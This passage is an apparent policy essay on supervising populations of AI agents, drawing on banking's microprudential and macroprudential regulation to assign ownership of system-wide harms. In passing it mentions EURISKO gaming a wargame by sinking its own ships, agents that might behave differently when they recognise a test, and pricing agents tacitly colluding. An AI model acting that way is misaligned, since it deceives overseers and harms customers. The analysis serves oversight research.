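This is part of an argument that AI suits microprudential work better than macroprudential work. The argument is about AI that supervisors use themselves, not about supervising agents. The criteria are whether the AI has enough data, fixed rules and clear objectives, whether one authority can decide alone, whether anyone can be held responsible, and whether mistakes would be catastrophic. Routine supervision of single firms does well on most of these criteria because it produces plenty of data, the rules rarely change while someone is applying them,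 and most mistakes do little damage. Work on systemic crises does badly because the events are rare and the objective is vague.

A vague objective can be worse than none. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of EURISKO, a program from the 1980s. Nobody had told it not to sink its own ships, and it won a naval wargame by sinking the slowest ones to keep the fleet manoeuvrable. AI has become far more capable since they wrote, so their doubts about its reasoning are less justified now. But it still can't learn from crises that haven't happened, or settle what a government wants to protect.

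Researchers can copy a population of agents and crash it a thousand times, which nobody can do with a banking system. The market experiments did this on a small scale. Such tests partly make up for the missing history, but bank supervisors' experience shows that simulations can miss dangers. Borio, in the 2014 article *Macroprudential frameworks*, called stress tests of the whole system "woefully deficient" as early-warning devices because none had identified the serious weaknesses behind the financial crisis. This was partly because the models couldn't capture sudden changes in behaviour. A simulation that runs the actual agents should capture these better, unless the agents behave differently when they recognise a test. It will still cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include.

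### How well has it worked for banks?

Even with capital, licences and decades of data, macroprudential policy has a mixed record. Borio, who had done much to promote it, warned in the same article against expecting too much. He separated the aim of making banks resilient enough to survive a bust from that of restraining the boom that comes before it. Buffers built up in good years achieve the first if they are large enough. He judged that the tools had only limited success with the second, mainly because lending moves to wherever the rules are weakest. Four years later, BIS's *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* (2018) similarly concluded that the measures had strengthened the system and moderated credit growth, but hadn't always stopped dangerous imbalances from building up.

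Capital requirements were among the weaker tools for restraining booms. Borio found that limits on a borrower's debt relative to income worked better, and that limits on a loan relative to the property's value also worked better, though perhaps by a smaller margin. When Switzerland activated its countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that banks hold in good times, it seemed to have little effect on lending.

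Later evidence mostly fits this pattern. Zahradka and Gersl (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policy Across Macro-Financial Cycles*, found that limits on borrowers work best in upswings, when they hold down house prices and inflation with little effect on growth. According to Durante, Rusnák and Tereanu (2025), in *A decade of borrower-based measures in the banking union*, many more European countries now use such limits, probably because they work. Wider use is weaker evidence, since governments also copy each other. Kerola and Norring (2025), in *Effect of the countercyclical capital buffer on firm loans*, found that the buffer in Germany led small and medium-sized firms to get less credit and pay more for it, while large firms were unaffected.

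In banking, direct limits on what borrowers could do restrained risky lending best, and limits on an agent's permissions or reach are the same kind of tool. The lack of capital therefore looks less damaging for restraining risk. It looks more damaging for resilience, because capital did the most for resilience in banking and agents have no substitute for it. Evasion may also be a bigger problem with agents, since a deployer can move to another model or another country's servers much faster than a bank can move its loans.

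Politics slowed the policy as well. Few people objected to the general idea in 2009, but banks and governments fought over the numbers. Some Bank of England officials thought that banks should eventually hold capital worth 15 to 20 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. Basel III settled on 7 per cent, after other European regulators worried about the effect on their weaker banks. Even the policy's supporters disagreed about whether to trust banks' own risk models and whether to split up the largest banks. Officials were also cautious because they had little experience. The strictest measures apply only in a boom, so years passed before anyone could test them.

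Bank supervisors once had too few tools and now have several that overlap. The European Central Bank (2026) suggests assigning each tool to the goal where it has a relative advantage, even if another tool would be more effective there in absolute terms. For agents, nobody has the evidence to compare tools this way.

### What would defeat the distinction?

None of these differences makes individual checks sufficient. They would be sufficient if agents failed independently and ignored one another, because system-wide harm would then be the sum of separate failures, which would be fairly predictable in a large population. They would also be sufficient if someone could write a standard for single agents that guaranteed a safe overall outcome whatever the other agents did. The evidence so far suggests that neither condition holds. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes,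 and pricing agents that compete in one setting keep prices high in another. Most of that evidence comes from tests and simulations, so real deployments could still turn out to be safer.

Safety engineers already knew that reliable parts can make an unsafe whole. Banking adds the top-down method and the attention to common exposure, which a study of interactions would miss. Nagaraj and Lee find that much of the routine of bank supervision also carries over, including inventories, independent testing and continuous monitoring, but that the capital rules do not.

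In the speech *Macroprudential frameworks*, Borio (2018) described the change in how people think about risk as "probably the most enduring gain" from the macroprudential effort. That supports the view that the distinction helps locate causes even without bank-style tools. But in banking, the idea alone did not prevent the 2008 crisis. By then the term was almost three decades old, and only a few countries had rules to match, such as Spain's requirement that banks set aside more for bad loans in good years and Canada's limit on leverage.

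## What should a systemic supervisor own?

A systemic supervisor would be a public body responsible for system-wide harm from agent populations, whether it comes from common exposure, contagion or emergent interaction. That remit is too broad to be useful, because developers, deployers and existing regulators can already deal with many of these harms. Here, owning a risk means being accountable for it and having the power to reduce it, even if others do most of the work.

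### Three ways to divide responsibility

If the systemic supervisor were responsible for every harm above a set size, say $100 million, it would take on some cases that a single firm's regulator could handle. Knight Capital's faulty trading software cost the firm more than $460 million, but better checks at Knight would have prevented the accident. A supervisor of the whole system would have had little to add to the work of Knight's own regulator.

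A size rule can also miss harm that arrives in small amounts. Suppose pricing agents overcharge customers by a total of $10 a day in each of 50,000 local markets. Customers lose $3,650 a year in each market and $182.5 million across all of them. Whether that passes the threshold depends on how someone counts it, as one harm or as 50,000. Also, someone has to be responsible for preventing a harm before it happens, when nobody yet knows how large it will be.

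Dividing harms by origin would give the systemic supervisor only the emergent ones. This has some appeal, since checks on single agents can't catch them. But the supervisor would have to hand off harms from common exposure, such as the restocking agents' misread units. It would also be responsible for trivial cases, such as two corner shops whose agents settle on a high price for umbrellas. And because investigators often can't tell from totals whether agents shared a flaw or reacted to one another, officials could spend the first days of a crisis arguing about which supervisor should handle it.

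The remaining option is to assign each harm according to who could remedy it. If a single developer, deployer or sector regulator could remove the risk, it would own that risk, and the systemic supervisor would own the rest. Knight and its regulator would then be responsible for Knight's accident. The supplier would be responsible for the harm from early orders because it could ration its stock, even though this is a clear case of emergent harm. The systemic supervisor would be responsible for a weakness shared by models from several companies.

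Read literally, this rule would leave the misread units entirely to the developer, because it could have withdrawn the update. But the developer may not know how many shops depend on its model, and it has no reason to pay for all the testing those shops would want. The rule therefore has to depend on whether anyone has the information and incentive, as well as the power, to remove the risk.

It also needs a minimum size of harm. Otherwise the systemic supervisor would be responsible for every nuisance that no single organisation can fix, such as two companies' scheduling agents that keep moving each other's meetings. With both changes, the systemic supervisor owns a risk if the harm to the public could be large and no single developer, deployer or sector regulator has the information, power and incentive to reduce it to a tolerable level. The origin of the harm still matters for choosing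 the remedy.

### Rules that follow the model or the lab

The EU's AI Act takes another approach, based on capability and reach. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that depend on the models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

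According to Reed and colleagues, that status requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, guard against misuse, monitor it and report serious incidents.

These duties cover part of common exposure, since a flaw in a widely used advanced model can spread in the way the definition describes. But capability and wide use don't always go together. Suppose a modest model, trained with a tenth of the threshold computing, reads prescriptions in every pharmacy in a country. The Commission may consider the number of users when it designates models, but the definition still ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities. The Act also covers a very capable model that only three companies use. That makes sense for dangers such as help with building weapons, but the model adds little to the risk of joint failure.

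The Act's approach is weakest on interactions between agents. Agents on five developers' models could all sell into a falling market even if each developer had evaluated its own model properly. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer doesn't have to predict how the risks of a bank using its model in Frankfurt differ from those of a bank using it in London, and probably couldn't. Yet the pricing experiments found that such details can determine whether agents compete or keep prices high.

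In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation that also works mainly lab by lab. Each leading lab would have to assess its risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures suit dangers that a single powerful model could pose, but they would not help evaluators inside a lab learn how many hospitals could lose their booking systems at the same time.

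### Why firms do too little by themselves

Even a firm that can reduce a system-wide risk may not have enough reason to do so. Nagaraj and Lee show this for cyberattacks that spread between firms. Each firm in their model decides how much of its own risk to remove, and each further reduction costs more than the last. The firm counts the breaches that it would suffer itself, including any that spread to others and come back. It ignores the breaches that it causes elsewhere. Compared with what would be best for all the firms together, it falls short by

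shortfall = (expected loss without prevention / steepness of costs) × reach

The shortfall is a share of the firm's initial risk. Reach is the average number of further breaches that one breach at the firm causes elsewhere, directly or through other firms.

Suppose an unprotected firm has a 10 per cent chance of a breach each year, and a breach costs whoever suffers it $10 million. The firm's expected loss is $1 million a year. Removing a share c of the risk costs $2 million × c², so the steepness of costs is $4 million. The firm does best for itself by removing a quarter of the risk. If each breach at the firm causes two more elsewhere (a reach of two), removing three-quarters would be best for everyone combined, so the firm falls short by half the risk. Removing three-quarters would cost the firm $1.125 million a year and save it only $750,000. With a reach of one, the shortfall would be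 a quarter of the risk.

Persuading firms to co-operate wouldn't solve this, according to Nagaraj and Lee, because each firm's best choice in the model is the same whatever the others do. A binding contract between all the firms could work in principle but would be hard to arrange among thousands of deployers. The alternatives are to cut connections between firms or impose a minimum level of prevention. In a simulated network of 200 firms, setting each firm's minimum according to its reach reduced the expected harm by 39.1 per cent. However, the simulation's parameters are invented, and its regulator knows every link between firms, which no real regulator of agents does.

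This result concerns faults that spread, so it doesn't directly cover common exposure. Nagaraj and Lee address that with a separate argument, in which an attacker chooses what to attack. Their earlier illustration had a fixed 3 per cent chance of a shock and a floor of 0.75 per agent, however many agents there were. If the attacker instead tries harder as more agents share the model, so that the chance of a shock is the number of agents divided by 2,000, the floor per agent is 0.16 with one agent, 0.75 with 60 and 1.15 with 100. Each deployer that adopts the shared model makes it a slightly more attractive target, and most of the added risk falls on other deployers.

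A widely used model may also be better defended, and attacking it may bring a harsher response. Nagaraj and Lee allow for both possibilities. In another invented example, a profit-seeking attacker who fears punishment prefers the shared model to an easier target only when at least 36 agents depend on it, while an attacker who mainly wants to do damage prefers it when at least five do.

Tucker (2015), in *Microprudential Versus Macroprudential Supervision*, explains why making banks pay for damage afterwards doesn't work, although it would be simpler than supervising them. In a systemic crisis, the banks that owe compensation have failed, and society may have become too poor for anyone to compensate the victims fully. A large AI developer might survive such claims, but a small deployer whose agent started an outbreak could never pay for all the damage. Liability can still help with smaller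 harms.

### The case for existing regulators

There is a reasonable case against creating a systemic supervisor. Competition authorities already deal with high prices, and financial authorities with bank runs. Hospital regulators understand what a missed dose does to a patient, and central banks know how fast a bank can raise cash. A new body would have to learn both. New boundaries between authorities also cause disputes. A VoxEU column on bank supervision predicted "difficult turf battles" between microprudential and macroprudential authorities, because the two share an ultimate aim but have different intermediate objectives.

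But existing regulators would find it hard to add up risks across sectors. Suppose hospitals, banks and shops each run 100 agents, and each sector's regulator allows at most 40 of them to run on any one model. If all three sectors run 40 agents on the same model, 120 agents can fail together. Suppose also that the units of harm equal the square of the number of agents that fail, because hospitals need payments and deliveries too. Each regulator, looking only at its own sector, would expect 1,600 units of harm, or 4,800 across the three. The joint failure would do 14,400, three times as much, even though every sector stayed within its limit.

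A committee of existing regulators could do the adding up, but experience in finance isn't encouraging. Another VoxEU column describes the broad committees that governments set up after the financial crisis, such as the European Systemic Risk Board and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, as "not very efficient". Members with different goals may manipulate information and vote strategically. The column recommends giving one institution final responsibility.

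Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that microprudential and macroprudential supervision need each other. He compares the financial system's resilience to a common pasture, which each firm depletes when it secretly takes extra risk. One body has to decide how large a shock the system must withstand and what that requires of each part. Microprudential supervisors then look for firms quietly evading those requirements. Somebody also has to adjust the requirements when conditions change.

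Agent populations would need the same division of labour. A systemic supervisor could limit how many hospitals use one model, but it would rely on the hospital regulator to notice that two products with different names run on the same model. The hospital regulator can't tell how reliable a model must be without knowing who else depends on it.

Tucker also wants both kinds of supervisor to have the same objective, the resilience of the system. That goes too far for agents. An agent that leaks one patient's file has harmed that patient, even if the health system keeps working, and the patient needs a regulator responsible for harm to individuals. The sector regulators should keep their existing duties to individuals, so they will sometimes disagree with the systemic supervisor.

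### When everyone chooses the safest model

In banking, such disagreements arise partly because both kinds of supervisor use the same tools, as a 2015 speech from the ECB's supervisory arm noted. BIS (2024) points to banks' capital targets, which have to serve both objectives. For agents, the tool in dispute is permission to run a particular model.

Suppose 100 hospitals in a region use AI agents to manage emergency admissions, and a hospital closes to new emergencies for the day if its agent breaks down. Model A breaks down on 1 day in 100 and model B on 2 days in 100, at unrelated times. Ambulances can take patients elsewhere as long as no more than 60 hospitals are closed. The hospital regulator considers each hospital separately and recommends model A to all of them. All 100 hospitals therefore close together on three or four days a year, and ambulances have nowhere in the region to take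 new emergencies.

If 60 hospitals used model A and 40 used model B, this would happen only when both models broke down on the same day, about once in 14 years. But the average number of hospitals closed on any day would rise from 1 to 1.4. This is the regulator's dilemma again, with a different official favoring each option.

The systemic supervisor should have the final say on how many hospitals may use model A, because the danger depends on the total number. The hospital regulator should still decide how often any model may break down and which hospitals should use model B. The regulator would probably choose those with the best manual backup.

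The case for overruling the hospital regulator is weaker if the models tend to fail together. If model B were also down on half the days model A is down, the region would have nowhere to send emergencies on nearly two days a year. The 40 hospitals on model B would have just as many extra breakdowns, but the region would get much less protection. Models from different companies share many weaknesses, so the systemic supervisor should have to produce evidence about joint failures before it overrules the hospital regulator. It should also check whether paper records and extra staff would cost less than a second model.

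A charge could replace the fixed limit. Nagaraj and Lee argue that existing rules for critical technology suppliers in the EU and UK require firms to assess concentration but don't limit it. They recommend caps and a charge that rises with concentration, like the extra capital that regulators require from the largest banks. With a charge, the hospitals that lose least by switching would move first, and no official would have to choose them. But if the supervisor set the charge too low, nearly everyone would stay on model A. A cap is safer when one more user could cause a crisis in the region.

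### When everyone stops at once

The opposite conflict arises when each deployer is cautious. A 2014 ECB speech describes the same problem in banking, where many banks may cut their holdings at once in a downturn to meet their capital ratios. Each bank obeys its supervisor, but together they make the downturn worse.

Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each check 100 prescriptions a day using agents built on the same model. If a pharmacy halts its agent, its prescriptions go to a shared team of human pharmacists who can check 30,000 a day. A researcher reports a possible flaw in the model. The flaw has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and if it is, it harms 1 patient in 1,000. Waiting a day for a prescription also harms 1 patient in 1,000.

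| Response | Prescriptions left waiting | Expected number of patients harmed that day |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 agents keep running | 0 | 20 |
| 300 agents halt | 0 | 14 |
| All 1,000 agents halt | 70,000 | 70 |

Any single pharmacy is right to halt, because the human team can easily handle another 100 prescriptions. But if every pharmacy halts, the team is overwhelmed and the precaution does more harm than the flaw was expected to do. A full halt is still better than halting 300 agents if the flaw would harm 1 patient in 100, because an expected 70 patients would be harmed instead of 140.

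No pharmacy can see how many others are about to stop, so the systemic supervisor should decide how many stop and in what order. The pharmacy regulator should choose which pharmacies, starting with those that handle the most dangerous drugs.

Current law could require suspensions that a systemic supervisor would want to delay. Reed and colleagues interpret Article 26(5) of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, as an absolute duty to suspend a system when its user has reason to think it may pose a risk. That rule makes sense for one user at a time. A supervisor who wanted 700 pharmacies to keep using a system would need a legal power to delay their suspensions, and the pharmacies would need protection from penalties for obeying. Someone would also have to compensate patients if the flaw turned out to be real. Because such a power is easy to abuse, any order should expire within days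 unless the supervisor renews it and publishes the reasons.

A less drastic remedy, used in banking, is to build up slack in advance and let firms use it in a crisis. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) proposes moving towards a single capital buffer that authorities can release in times of stress, so that banks can keep lending. For the pharmacies, the equivalent is a larger human team. If that team could check 100,000 prescriptions a day, every agent could stop without leaving anyone waiting. But somebody would have to pay for pharmacists who are idle on most days, and no single pharmacy has much reason to do so.

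Financial authorities have already noticed the danger. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, notes in its summary of the July report that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

### What powers would settle such disputes?

The systemic supervisor needs the final say on totals and timing, and sector regulators need the final say on the minimum standard for each agent. Tucker suggests powers that would fit this split. The body responsible for the whole system could override microprudential supervisors' rules when there would otherwise be a material threat to stability, and it would have a duty to make public recommendations on anything outside its control. It would not control taxes, so a charge on concentration that amounted to a tax would need the legislature's approval.

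Elected politicians should also decide how much risk of a crisis the public will accept. For example, whether a second model is worth the additional breakdowns at 40 hospitals is partly a matter of values.

One agency can perform both functions, but Tucker thinks each function then needs its own committee, because agencies with several tasks tend to concentrate on the most visible one. Most members of each committee should serve only on that committee. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee oversees the financial system as a whole, while other bodies supervise individual firms.

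Agreeing on these powers before a crisis would help. Alessandri and Panetta argue in *The Coordination of Micro and Macro-Prudential Supervision in Europe* that conflicts between the two kinds of supervisor are more likely in economies with a few dominant banks. They also expect conflicts to worsen in downturns, when making banks safer can slow the recovery. If the same holds for agents, conflicts are likely to be frequent, because most agent products depend on a few model families. The BIS brief recommends bringing both kinds of expertise into stress tests, which can ease tensions without weakening either authority's mandate. A joint exercise could simulate the pharmacy scenario and show which supervisors think they are in charge.

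A systemic supervisor would depend on information that firms may prefer not to have. Reed and colleagues observe that careful monitoring produces evidence against the firm that does it, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The supervisor would therefore need the power to demand records showing which models a firm's agents use and which other agents they can reach. It might get better records if firms that reported problems early faced lower penalties.

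### What authorities and researchers propose

Financial authorities have been clearer about the problem than about who should own it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended. This emergent harm is close to Barr's worry about bank runs.

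The committee judged that important financial functions still made limited use of agents, and it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. In an October survey reported in Business Quarter, 80 per cent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions. Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so they don't measure how much money the agents control. In a 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

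The Bank is also running tests, including Project Logos, a study with the BIS of AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said the testing would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, April 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). A systemic supervisor should run such tests because no trading firm can run them on its rivals' agents.

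The Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulators internationally, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. Business Quarter says the topics include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The practices look microprudential because they are mostly things a firm does for itself, and many firms could follow all of them while still depending on the same model.

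The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board gave more attention to the system in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (December 2025). It proposed adjusting financial authorities' existing tools, such as capital and liquidity requirements and the circuit breakers that pause trading. It also wanted AI providers and users to have "skin in the game" by bearing some of the losses they cause. That would narrow the gap Nagaraj and Lee identify, but wouldn't close it unless firms also paid for harm that spread beyond their own customers.

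Reed and colleagues come closest to a rule based on remedy. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but give others in the supply chain a share of the responsibility, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This works well for a flaw that a developer knew about and a bank did not, but less well for the early orders, where 1,000 agents each contributed a little and none could have prevented the shortage. They partly recognise this difficulty when they point out that existing macroprudential tools address human failures, not failures that emerge between agents. Their claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional is less convincing, because banks that all tighten lending in a recession don't intend to act together.

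The most concrete proposal is to supervise AI developers as critical third parties, a status that British law provides for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In April 2026, the Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the British regime by the end of the year. The Bank said in its July report that recent advances in AI underlined the need to put that regime into operation. In August, Nagaraj and Lee found that no country had yet designated a foundation-model provider under its regime.

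Designation would let financial authorities supervise a developer directly, which would help with a flaw that many banks share, but it wouldn't show them how many hospitals and shops depend on the same model. A government that doesn't want a new agency could give the job of tracking this to an existing one, as long as that agency's remit covers every sector and it can overrule other agencies on totals.

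### Who should own which harm?

The table applies the remedy rule's tests of information, incentive and size to eight harms. "Both" means the systemic supervisor and another body each own a separate part of the problem.

| Harm | Owner | Reason | Cost of a wrong allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retailer's agent adds a zero to an order and empties a warehouse | Another body: the retailer, under its usual regulator | One firm's checks would have prevented it | The systemic supervisor spends its time on ordinary accidents, and retailers become less careful |
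| A bad update disables agents in hospitals, banks and shops | Both: the developer repairs the model, and the systemic supervisor limits dependence on it | The developer can fix the flaw but has too little reason to protect all its users' customers | Each sector regulator accepts a risk that is too large when added up |
| Models from several companies make the same mistake | Systemic supervisor | No developer can correct its rivals' models | Every model passes its own test, and nobody measures joint failure |
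| A false message spreads between different companies' agents | Both: deployers protect their agents, and the systemic supervisor sets rules for links between companies | Each company sees only its own links and ignores the harm it passes on | Every company looks safe while the whole network is past the threshold for an outbreak |
| Restocking agents all order early | Another body: the supplier | The supplier can ration orders or hide its stock level | A national body regulates a problem that one warehouse could solve |
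| Agents speed up a run on a bank | Both: the central bank handles the run, and the systemic supervisor identifies shared models and triggers | The central bank can lend to the bank but may not know that agents in other sectors react to the same signal | Two authorities give different orders when there are only minutes to act |
| Pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement | Another body: the competition authority, with wider legal powers where it needs them | It already protects customers and understands the markets | A supervisor that watches for crises overlooks a steady loss |
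| Every deployer halts its agents after a warning, and a shared service collapses | Systemic supervisor, with the sector regulator choosing who stops first | Each halt is sensible alone, and nobody else can see the total | Regulators enforce every suspension and cause the collapse, or one of them keeps dangerous agents running for too long |
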